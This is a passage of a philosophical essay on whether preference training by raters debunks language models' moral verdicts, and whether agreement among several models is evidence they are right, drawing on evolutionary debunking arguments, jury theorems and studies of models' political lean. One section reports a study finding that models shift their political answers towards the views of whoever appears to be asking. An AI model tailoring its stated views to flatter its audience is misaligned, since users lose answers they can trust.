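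The evolutionary argument asks people to doubt their own beliefs. The version for raters is addressed to someone who is deciding how much weight to give a model's answer, so it works even if the model believes nothing. In terms of probability, the answer should change a user's confidence in C according to

odds after = odds before · P(model says C | C is correct) / P(model says C | C is incorrect)

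If both premises are true, the model is equally likely to say C whether or not C is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A user who was 70% confident that the death penalty is wrong should still be 70% confident after hearing the model agree. Learning that raters selected the model's opposition is no reason to become more favourable to the death penalty either, because it shows only that the model's answer isn't evidence for either side.

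The argument also doesn't undermine the model's reasons. If a model mentions that courts have sentenced innocent people to death, users can check that and decide how much it matters, whatever led the model to mention it. But rater approval may have influenced which considerations the model mentions, so a user who checks every stated reason could still get a one-sided picture.

### Does approval cause the conclusion?

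The causal premise is controversial for evolution. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* examines the hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on and casts doubt on the claim that human morality is a product of natural selection at all. Nobody can rerun human evolution under different conditions to settle the question, so the nearest substitute is to compare related species. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, gives the example of chimpanzees and bonobos, which share 99.6% of their genes, although chimpanzees are far more violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent from the south bank, where bonobos evolved.

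The causal premise is much easier to test for models than for people, because researchers can retrain a model with different raters. When researchers reversed the labels on otherwise identical data, small models often reversed their stances. Outsiders cannot run this test on commercial assistants.

Even a clear result would establish only the causal premise. A child whose teacher marked 7 × 8 = 54 as correct would learn the wrong answer, but that is no reason to doubt a child who learned 56 from a competent teacher. Both children learned what their teachers approved, but only one teacher's approval depended on the facts. The reversed labels were unrelated to the merits of either side, but real raters' approval may be related to them.

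If a conclusion came from the pretraining text instead, the argument about raters would not apply, but a similar one might. It would depend on whether the people who wrote the text reached their conclusions by responding to reasons.

### Does approval depend on correctness?

Preference training aims at approval rather than truth, but this alone doesn't undermine a model's conclusions, because the training can still be reliable where approved and correct conclusions coincide. Vavova makes the corresponding point about evolution in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. Natural selection doesn't aim at true beliefs about cliffs and tigers either, but animals with false beliefs about them tended to die, so it produced mostly true ones. Similarly, raters who can see that a piece of code doesn't work will usually reject it, so training on their approval favours working code. The debunking argument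 therefore succeeds on moral questions only if approved and correct conclusions differ there, and Vavova calls the corresponding premise about evolution "Gap".

Raters may well respond to moral reasons. Someone comparing two answers about the death penalty may know about wrongful convictions and prefer the answer that takes them seriously. The model then inherits some of the raters' reliability. Suppose the conclusion raters favour has a 60% chance of being correct, whichever side it is on. The ratio in the formula is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a user who started at even odds should become 60% confident. If training amplifies the raters' preference until the model gives that conclusion 98% of the time, the user should still be only 60% confident, because amplification adds no information about which conclusion is correct. A user who already knew what the raters thought would learn nothing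 from the model's answer, unless the model had some other access to the reasons.

In many comparisons, both answers reach the same conclusion, and raters choose between them on tone or completeness without trying to judge the conclusion. If rewarding a style still changes the model's stance as a side effect, the second premise is very plausible for that stance.

We can also find evidence of unreliability without deciding which side is right. Suppose a developer could have hired any of many groups of raters, half of which would have approved C and half its opposite. Whichever is correct, a group chosen at random would produce a model with the correct conclusion half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. If 90% of the groups would have approved C, a random choice would lead to the correct conclusion 90% of the time if C is correct and 10% if it isn't, so we can't tell how reliable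 it is without a view about C. This reasoning casts doubt on a model's conclusions about abortion or immigration, where possible raters are divided, but not on its conclusion that racism is wrong.

Some philosophers base the evolutionary argument on this kind of contingency. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments in Ethics* (2014), an Oxford dissertation, rejects debunking arguments that rely on the claim that evolution did not select for true moral beliefs, and defends one based on our moral outlook reflecting "arbitrary contingencies" of our evolutionary history. Koon compares the evolution of morality to roulette, where a slightly different throw of the ball gives a different result.

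The argument from contingency wrongly treats all possible groups of raters alike. Most people would have had different opinions about medicine if they had grown up a thousand years ago, but that doesn't undermine what they learned from modern doctors. A developer could likewise dismiss what other groups would have approved if it chose its raters because they knew more about the relevant facts, but this would be harder to justify if it chose them because they were available and passed a screening test for other skills.

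### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova's main objection is that a debunker cannot establish Gap without making moral assumptions.

If moral assumptions are allowed, we can assume that pain is bad and survival is generally good. Evolution inclined us to believe both, so at least some of the beliefs it gave us are true, and we can use them to find and correct our mistakes elsewhere. If moral assumptions are not allowed, morality could be about anything. Our highest duty might be to throw ourselves off cliffs, or morality might require exactly what helps us survive. We would then have no grounds for saying that the true moral beliefs differ from the ones evolution favoured, and so no evidence that we are mistaken. Vavova concludes that the debunker has not given us a reason for general moral scepticism in either case, though she does not claim to have shown that our moral beliefs are true.

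The same dilemma arises for raters. If we may assume that cruelty is wrong, then raters who approved of condemning it were right, and we can test the model's other conclusions against what we already know. Without any moral assumptions, we can't say that what raters approve of differs from what is correct.

Koon replies that one can have evidence that a source is unreliable without knowing anything about its subject. In one of Koon's examples, a physicist hands Pete a clicking black box and tells him it detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete calls the number stamped on the box and learns that it was built as a metronome and discarded because it couldn't keep time. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he has no idea what morphic resonance fields are or whether they exist. Koon explains that a thing made for one purpose is useless for most others, so learning what it was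 made for is evidence that it won't do some other, arbitrarily chosen job.

Koon extends this reasoning from evolved traits to instruments that people design. A model trained to win approval would then be a doubtful source of moral truth, just as a metronome is a doubtful detector. But the inference is only a rule of thumb, and more specific information can override it. Tree bark evolved to protect trees, so one wouldn't expect it to cure headaches, yet willow bark contains salicin, from which chemists derived aspirin. We know far more about models than Pete knows about his box, including that training on approval often produces correct answers where raters can check them. That weakens the comparison with the metronome, but the doubt remains for moral questions, where it is unclear whether raters can check the answers.

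Koon would also object to using moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs. Suppose a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of all people hallucinate geese. On the way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He can't reassure himself that he isn't hallucinating by pointing out that he sees geese. Koon says we must set aside the judgments whose reliability is in question and rely on independent evidence. But Koon admits that this requirement is the least secure part of the argument, and some philosophers think we should weigh all our evidence together.

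Vavova's dilemma is less of a problem for the debunking argument about raters. The evolutionary debunker wants people to give up beliefs they already hold, and Vavova reasonably asks for evidence that those beliefs are mistaken. Someone who decides not to become more confident because a model agreed with her gives up no belief. Lacking evidence that the model is usually right is reason enough for her decision, even if she has no evidence that it is usually wrong. Similarly, we don't need proof that a stranger's past tips failed before we decline to bet on their tip for a horse race.

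Users can also check a model against their own moral judgment, which lies outside its training. Koon's example of a successful independent check is reading. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have given us the ability to read, but we can confirm that we have it by writing a note and asking a friend what it means. People facing the evolutionary argument have no such check on their moral sense as a whole. Checking a model this way works well for conclusions that almost everyone accepts. On contested questions, where users most need to know whether the model is reliable, they learn little from the check. If the model opposes the death penalty, for example, users will pass or fail it according to their own view of the death penalty.

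### Does the argument spread to everything a model says?

Rater approval doesn't undermine a conclusion simply by causing it. All of a model's answers come from its training, so if it did, nobody could rely on a model's statement that Paris is the capital of France. The same argument would apply to people, who learn most of what they know from parents and teachers who praised some answers and corrected others.

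The second premise keeps the argument from applying to facts about Paris. Many people who wrote about the city had access to them, and raters could look them up, so approval depended on correctness. The argument applies only where approval depends weakly or not at all on correctness, and that condition doesn't separate factual questions from moral ones. A rater may be unable to judge a forecast of next year's inflation, and then approval won't track its accuracy, but the same rater may be well able to judge that an answer recommending torture for fun is morally wrong.

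Philosophers have raised a more specific version of the same worry, that evolutionary debunking undermines itself. The argument relies on principles about when a belief is justified, and evolution may also have shaped our acceptance of those principles. Koon answers that this wouldn't rescue moral beliefs. Suppose someone learns that a drug has distorted all his judgments about what he should do and what he should believe. He can no longer trust the principle that gives him reason to doubt his recent moral conclusions. But he now has more to doubt, and those conclusions are no more trustworthy than before.

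The version of the argument about raters mostly avoids this circularity, because people can assess it without relying on the model whose answers are in doubt. If they ask the model how it formed its views, the argument becomes circular again, because raters' preferences may have shaped that answer too. Raters may have liked the answer that it reached its view of abortion by weighing the arguments, or the more modest answer that its moral opinions merely reflect its training.

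### The escape through reasoning

When people reach a conclusion by following an argument, evolution doesn't fully explain why they believe it. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics. Evolution may explain why humans can tell two lions from three, but mathematicians accept a theorem because they have followed the proof. If there are moral truths, people may likewise hold some of their moral beliefs partly because they recognize the reasons for them.

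Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use debunking selectively, arguing that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Natural selection would understandably favour creatures that care about themselves, but it is much harder to see why it would favour equal concern for strangers. Defenders of impartial concern can say that people arrive at it by reasoning. Koon supports debunking but allows that it might fail if our moral beliefs came from a general ability to process information that natural selection had never shaped for moral purposes.

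Language models might escape this objection in the same way. If training on checkable tasks, such as mathematics and programming, produces a general ability to follow reasons, and a model uses that ability to reach a conclusion about the death penalty, raters' approval doesn't fully explain the conclusion. The model could then be more reliable than its raters, because it could notice implications they missed.

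Some of this ability plausibly carries over to ethics, because moral arguments contain parts that aren't specifically moral, but it is uncertain how much. A model that is good at finding errors in proofs may also detect that someone has contradicted himself about when killing is justified, or that a study of deterrence doesn't support the claim made for it. However, checkable tasks have a standard of success, and there is no comparable standard for weighing a murderer's punishment against the risk of executing an innocent person. A model that reasons well from a mistaken starting point can still consistently reach mistaken conclusions.

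Koon raises this problem for human ethics. Almost every moral theory presupposes that other people's interests count and that we sometimes ought to do what we don't want to do. Koon thinks that if natural selection made us accept these two ideas regardless of whether they are true, everything we build on them is in doubt, however carefully we reason. A model's starting points would likewise have to come from human text and human approval. Defenders of moral reasoning can answer that mathematics also starts from unproved assumptions, and that "suffering is bad" is at least as evident as many of them.

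The existing experiments give little sign that better reasoning automatically makes moral verdicts more reliable. Reasoning models still changed their verdicts when the task format changed, and the small model rewarded for well-argued answers kept siding with whoever told the story. But neither experiment directly tested whether improved reasoning carries over to moral verdicts. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on mathematics and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then comparing how well their moral verdicts respond to new facts.

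Developers usually give reasoning models preference training too. If a model reasoned to a conclusion that raters disliked, this training could push it back towards the one they approved. If the model kept the unpopular conclusion and could defend it in unfamiliar cases, that would be hard to explain by rater approval alone, although the model might have inherited the conclusion from its pretraining text.

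### How the answer depends on what morality is

The discussion so far has assumed moral realism, the view that whether a moral conclusion is correct doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. Under realism, raters can all agree and still be wrong, so the debunker is right to ask why their approval would match the truth.

Constructivists believe that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. In the simple version that Dale and Saad describe, the moral truths are the ones a certain procedure of reflection would settle on if it started from people's actual moral attitudes and used all the relevant information. They compare this with etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk the rule that guests should thank their host, because our attitudes make it a rule, and different attitudes would have produced different rules. If raters' attitudes help determine what is morally correct, their approval is evidence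 of it.

If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, it matters whose attitudes count. If everyone's do, a few dozen contractors are a small and unrepresentative sample. If moral truth is relative to each person, a model could be right about abortion for its raters and wrong for the user who asked. A model that adjusted its answers to each user's values would then be closer to the truth than one that gave everyone the same answer. That is an odd result, because most people regard such behaviour as flattery.

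Approved conclusions can be wrong under constructivism too, because people's first reactions can differ from what they would think after reflection. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If reflection would reject this belief after taking account of certain facts about how it evolved, those facts count against the belief even under constructivism. Raters may similarly prefer an answer because it sounds kind, then change their minds when they learn that this was the reason. Their approval in a quick comparison is therefore weaker evidence of their considered attitudes than of their initial ones.

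Kahane argues that debunking presupposes objectivism, the view that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. Vavova disagrees, because her version of the evolutionary argument requires only that some true moral beliefs are not useful for survival, which people who reject realism can also accept. Her point seems to hold for the argument about raters too, since it requires only that raters can approve of an incorrect conclusion. A constructivist could deny that only by holding that raters' immediate approval makes a conclusion correct, which few people would accept.

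According to error theory, moral claims try to describe moral facts, but there are no such facts, so all moral claims are false. The claim that the death penalty is wrong would be false, and so would the claim that justice requires it. A model's answer would then support neither claim, whether or not raters had selected it, and even the wisest philosopher's answer would be no better. Koon suggests taking seriously the idea that morality is an illusion that evolution built into us to promote cooperation. On that view, we could still ask whether a model's moral answers help people live together, and raters' approval might be relevant to that.

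Few users have a settled view on whether moral realism is true, and their uncertainty affects how much the argument should move them. Dale and Saad point out that someone can accept that evolution would debunk all moral beliefs if realism were true, yet keep her own because she thinks realism is unlikely. Similarly, a user who leans towards constructivism can give raters' approval some weight if she thinks the attitudes of people like them matter.

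### Doubt about one conclusion and doubt about all of them

Debunking arguments can target a single moral belief or all of them. Philosophers have used evolution to attack particular values, including the desire for retribution and the tendency to favour our own species. Kahane objects that if evolution undermines all moral beliefs, a philosopher cannot use it to discredit retribution and then rely on other moral beliefs with the same kind of origin. Even without the argument against all moral beliefs, he thinks debunking would require far more radical changes to our values than its users expect.

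People who argue about political bias in models can make a similar mistake. A conservative might dismiss a model's support for immigration because its raters were liberal, and a liberal might dismiss the opposite conclusion from a model trained by conservatives. If the raters' politics is enough to dismiss one conclusion, it is enough to dismiss both. Treating the balanced answer as the unbiased one is also a mistake, because developers select for balanced answers too.

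A selective argument needs a reason to think that approval had less to do with correctness in this case than in others. Chatbots' tendency to recommend inaction in moral dilemmas may be such a case. If it comes from a caution that people approved of in chatbots generally, those people weren't judging the dilemmas themselves. The model would then be much like Koon's aliens, who still avoid the forests after the danger has gone. Someone can accept this explanation and still give weight to the same model's view that torture is wrong.

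General doubt about models' moral verdicts would disrupt our beliefs much less than general doubt about our own. Dale and Saad note that when an argument would undermine much of what we believe, rejecting it may be more reasonable than rebuilding our beliefs around it. Someone who gave up all her moral beliefs would hardly know how to live, but if she only stopped counting a model's moral verdicts as evidence, she would keep every belief she had for other reasons and could still use the model to find arguments and facts she had overlooked.

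## Is agreement among models evidence that they are right?

When five assistants from different companies reach the same moral verdict, their agreement may impress even a user who gives one model's verdict little weight. How much that agreement should count depends on how independent the models are of each other and on whether any of them is reliable. Agreement among witnesses usually makes a claim more credible because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake separately, but they could easily all repeat the same mistake if they heard the story from one person.

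### How much agreement is worth

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that each juror has the same chance, above one half, of voting correctly. It also assumes that the votes are independent, in the sense that someone who already knew the truth could learn nothing about one juror's vote from another's. Under these assumptions, as Dietrich and List explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority of a five-person jury is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury is right more than 99.99% of the time.

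The same reasoning applies to five models that all give a conclusion C. Suppose C starts with even odds and each model is right 70% of the time. Every independent model that supports C multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so after five of them the odds are

(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

or a probability of 98.6%. If all five repeat a single source that is right 70% of the time, the factor counts only once and the probability is 70%.

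Usually we don't know which of these situations we are in. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the five share a source and a 20% chance that they are independent. The weighted average of 70% and 98.6% is about 76%, but the correct answer is about 71%:

P(all say C | C is correct) = 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.594

P(all say C | C is incorrect) = 0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.240

0.594 / (0.594 + 0.240) ≈ 0.71

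The average is too high because unanimity is itself evidence of a common source. Models that share a source always agree, while five independent models with this reliability would all agree only about 17% of the time. Seeing them agree raises the chance of a common source from 80% to about 96%. Even a slight suspicion of one makes a large difference:

| Chance of a common source before seeing the answers | Probability that C is correct after all five agree |
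|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 87.3% |
| 50% | 74.2% |
| 80% | 71.2% |
| 100% | 70.0% |

All these figures hold only if each model is right 70% of the time, which the debunker disputes. If raters' approval had nothing to do with correctness and nothing else made the models reliable, each would be right half the time. The factor would then be 0.5/0.5, or 1, and agreement among even a thousand independent models would leave even odds unchanged. If each were right only 40% of the time, the agreement of five independent models would lower the probability of C to about 12%.

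### Sharing evidence without copying

Judges can lack independence without copying each other. Dietrich and List imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same misleading evidence. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they can only correct each other's mistakes in interpreting it. If we knew that the defendant was innocent and that ten jurors had voted to convict, we would expect the eleventh to convict too. Dietrich and List prove that, in such cases, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows.

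Suppose the judges' shared evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time and each judge interprets it correctly five times out of six. Each judge is then right 70% of the time, as before. But when five judges agree, the probability that they are right is only about 80%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above that. For language models, the shared evidence is mostly what people have written about a question. Models trained by two companies that had no contact could still be limited by the same gaps in that writing.

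Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when a second expert's agreement gives a layperson any additional reason to believe something. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet counting them adds nothing. In general, if X has already said C, then Y's agreement is further evidence for C only if

P(Y says C | X says C, C is correct) > P(Y says C | X says C, C is incorrect)

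This condition can fail even if Y does not always follow X. If Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, but does so equally often whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman says Y can meet the condition either by having separate access to the facts, like a second eyewitness, or by examining X's reasons and being ready to reject them if they are bad. The agreement of a model trained on another model's answers could therefore still add evidence, if the model would have rejected a bad argument.

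Some philosophers think Goldman goes too far. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that his principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses a related objection by Jennifer Lackey. If a student checks a classmate's answer before copying it, or at least checks that the classmate is good at logic, the copied answer adds some evidence. According to Lackey, a student who copies blindly adds none because he is irrational, so we don't need a special rule about dependence to explain it.

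Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and no one copies anyone else. Dawn judges a chicken's sex from its head movements, a method that is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people judge by the chicken's strut, which is equally reliable. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions are in effect one opinion. Barnett proposes that a further opinion adds no evidence if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had.

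The models' agreement is fairly predictable because many of them learned from overlapping text, public data sets and one another's answers. When most of each model's raters favor the same answer, training can also make the models nearly unanimous. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it investigated fell in the economically left and socially libertarian part of the Political Compass, and it suggests that they may all draw on similar, politically tilted text. Someone who knows what four assistants say about abortion can probably guess what a fifth will say, so the fifth answer is weak evidence that they are right.

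Models may also agree because they adapt their answers to the same presumed questioner. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. All six leaned left on three sets of questions but moved right when the question came from someone presented as a conservative Republican. Models that leaned further left by default tended to move more, with a correlation of 0.80. The paper takes this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology. With only six models, the correlation is uncertain, and a model that starts further left also has more room to move right. But if the models answer neutral questions as though a left-leaning researcher had asked them, their agreement partly reflects that presumed audience and not the merits of the question.

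### Does training for truth make models lean left?

Agreement that comes from a common source can still be evidence that models are right, if that source is the truth. Astronomers in different countries agree about the next eclipse because they all calculate it correctly. The best case for the tracking hypothesis is that models agree for a similar reason, because learning to recognise true statements also leads them to certain political conclusions. A 2024 experiment seemed to find a similar effect, although the models it used are now old and small.

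*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examines which goal of post-training causes the left lean. Ordinary preference data mix helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so the researchers trained reward models on truthfulness alone. They used four data sets of true and false statements: one from Wikipedia, one of school-type science questions, one of questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and one of obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote. They paired each data set with three sizes of the open base model Pythia and trained each of the 12 combinations five times on different parts of the data.

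They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preferences also leaned left.

The lean varied by topic. The table adds each topic's own effect to the baseline that Fulay and colleagues report. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher, and positive ones that right-leaning statements did. The two columns use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable:

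| Topic | Reward models trained on preferences | Reward models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

One possible explanation for these results is that the facts favour the left on some questions, so a model that learns to prefer true answers will give left-leaning ones. The effect of size fits this explanation, since larger models generally learn more facts. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern from later work by Exler and colleagues, who found that agreement with left-leaning parties rises steadily with model size. But larger models also learn more of the associations in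 their training text, whether or not they are true.

The differences between topics fit a factual explanation less well. If facts were the main cause of the left lean, we would expect it to be strongest on climate change, where there is broad scientific consensus. In the models trained on truthfulness, climate change added almost nothing to the baseline. The lean was more than three times as strong on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about interests and values. On the death penalty, these models preferred the right-leaning statements.

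The truthfulness data might instead carry a political slant. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others. They removed it before training, and the lean remained. A slant could survive this if, for example, the people who compiled the questions had been quicker to notice misconceptions common on one side. The political statements could be slanted too, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them and may have made one side sound more reasonable, even though the researchers told it to match style and length.

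A third reading is that the models learned a style. False statements might contain more negations, for example, and so might right-leaning ones. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. On the generated facts, its scores leaned the same way as the larger models', so style may explain the result there. Its scores showed no clear relationship on the other three data sets, though the test could miss features of style that extend over a whole sentence. Reward models do respond to form. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites work showing that lists, links, bold text and emojis change their preferences. It also reports that correcting for such biases made the resulting language models more truthful in three of four settings, but it did not measure their politics.

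Fulay and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. They say the source of the lean needs further research. They warn that their models may have learned quirks of the data rather than truth, that what counts as political changes over time, and that their own view of politics is Western and centred on the US. They also studied only reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how an assistant trained on those models' scores would answer.

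### Separating the facts from the values

The paper on economic reasoning points out that opinion questions show which positions a model seems to endorse, but not whether ideology distorts its reasoning about verifiable claims. Most political disputes involve both moral and factual questions. In the death penalty debate, whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people are factual questions, however hard they are to answer, while whether a murderer deserves to die is a moral one. Two people can accept the same figures on wrongful convictions and still disagree about the death penalty because one of them cares more about retribution.

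Agreement among models on the factual parts of a contested question can be good evidence that they are right, because pretraining text contains the work of people who investigated the facts, and raters can check some answers. If all the models agree that human activity is warming the climate, the evidence for warming explains their agreement better than the raters' politics does. But a model that is reliable about the climate may be no more reliable than its raters on how much people alive today should sacrifice for those born a century from now.

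In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) goes much further and argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model will contradict false claims about vaccines and the climate, and Hagendorff cites evidence that such claims are more common on the far right. A harmless model will avoid hateful or excluding language, which he regards as a progressive aim. He thinks calling the result a bias misunderstands the training, because a neutral model would have to be indifferent to harm.

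The argument from honesty is plausible where one side makes more false claims about a topic, but it supports a lean only on those topics. Models trained on truthfulness preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. The argument from harmlessness depends on which harms and values developers include. Hagendorff himself notes that a right-wing version of the training might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, which developers' guidelines leave out. If different guidelines would have produced a different lean, the models' agreement on moral questions reflects the guidelines.

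Hagendorff gives reasons to think the left's values are better, citing studies that associate left-led governments with less inequality, longer lives and lower military spending. Even if these governments caused those outcomes, a conservative could reply that economic growth, personal liberty and national defence matter too. The original moral dispute is about how much weight each of these outcomes and values deserves.

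### Moral agreement between societies

Some philosophers think agreement can support moral conclusions even without a factual check. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies have been moving towards the same values for centuries and that the best explanation is that these values are correct. He calls these values liberalism, which he defines as recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. This is much broader than the liberalism of one American party, and mainstream politicians on both sides would accept it.

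Huemer's evidence is historical. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. By modern standards there were no democracies in 1800, and about half of all countries are democracies today. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Huemer thinks debunkers cannot explain these changes. He argues that biological evolution is too slow to account for changes like the abolition of segregation in the US in the 1960s, and that appealing to culture doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction on slavery, torture, war and women's rights.

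In Huemer's explanation, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than the rest and see some of their society's errors. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers like him shift opinion a little, making it easier for the next generation to go further. Nobody has to see the whole truth, as long as the small corrections tend to go in the right direction.

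Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts that moral views have converged but explains this without appealing to moral truth. Most people dislike being abused by the powerful, so they demand better treatment when they can. Women, colonised peoples and black Americans all fought for their own rights. People also empathise more easily as societies become safer and richer, which would explain growing concern for animals, who cannot protest. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks objective moral truth, because natural selection can explain empathy whether or not it leads us to correct conclusions. He concludes that the convergence by itself supports neither moral realism nor its rejection.

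A realist could reply that self-interest is relevant to morality. If moral rules are those that everybody would have reason to accept, then oppressed people's resistance to a rule is evidence that the rule is wrong. A realist who says this gives up the idea that moral truth is entirely independent of what people want, and Huemer would probably not accept the reply.

Cofnas mentions another explanation, that societies come to share a moral outlook because they trade, exchange information and live through the same world wars. If that is right, the dozens of countries that abolished slavery did not all discover independently that it was wrong, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence, as counting the guru's followers does.

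Today's models add very little to Huemer's argument. They learned from text already shaped by the trend, so we would expect them to oppose slavery whether or not moral truth explains the trend. They are more like people who grew up in these societies than like another society that reached the same view independently. Preference training also rewards what most raters already approve of, while on Huemer's account progress begins with people who disagree with the majority.

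A model could provide new evidence if its moral views went beyond those common in its training text, as Locke's went beyond those common in his society. One could train a model only on writing from before the abolition of slavery, give it no feedback on moral questions, and test whether it opposed slavery when prompted to reason about it. The result would still be hard to interpret, because that writing includes arguments by early opponents of slavery. For the result to count as new evidence, the model would have to favour those arguments over the far more numerous defences, for reasons it also applied to other cases.

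### What would make agreement informative

The most direct way to make agreement better evidence would be to give models different texts and different raters. Researchers could train one model mainly on Chinese text and another mainly on English, and have conservatives rate one model's answers and progressives the other's. If the two models still reached the same conclusion on euthanasia, neither group's approval would easily explain it. The models' training would have to be truly separate, since a Chinese model that merely repeated conclusions learned from an American assistant's answers would fail Goldman's condition.

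Such separation could make the models less competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, training each model on a different tenth of the available writing would make the models more independent, but each would know less about the question. It would be better to train them all on the established facts and vary the moral writing and the ratings.

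Agreement on a conclusion that raters disliked could be stronger evidence than agreement on one they liked, even if each model reached the disliked conclusion only occasionally. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives an unpopular conclusion 20% of the time if it is correct and 5% of the time if it isn't. One such answer multiplies the odds that the conclusion is correct by 4. If three independent models all gave it, they would multiply the odds by 64, raising even odds to a probability of about 98%. If models instead gave a popular conclusion 98% of the time when it was correct and 95% of the time when it wasn't, agreement among three of them would barely change the odds.

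Even when raters dislike a conclusion, models could share it because they inherited it from pretraining or acquired it as a side effect of rewards for something else. Several chatbots prefer inaction in moral dilemmas much more strongly than people do, and it would be a mistake to treat this shared preference as a moral discovery. Changing the facts of the dilemmas would help researchers exclude such cases.
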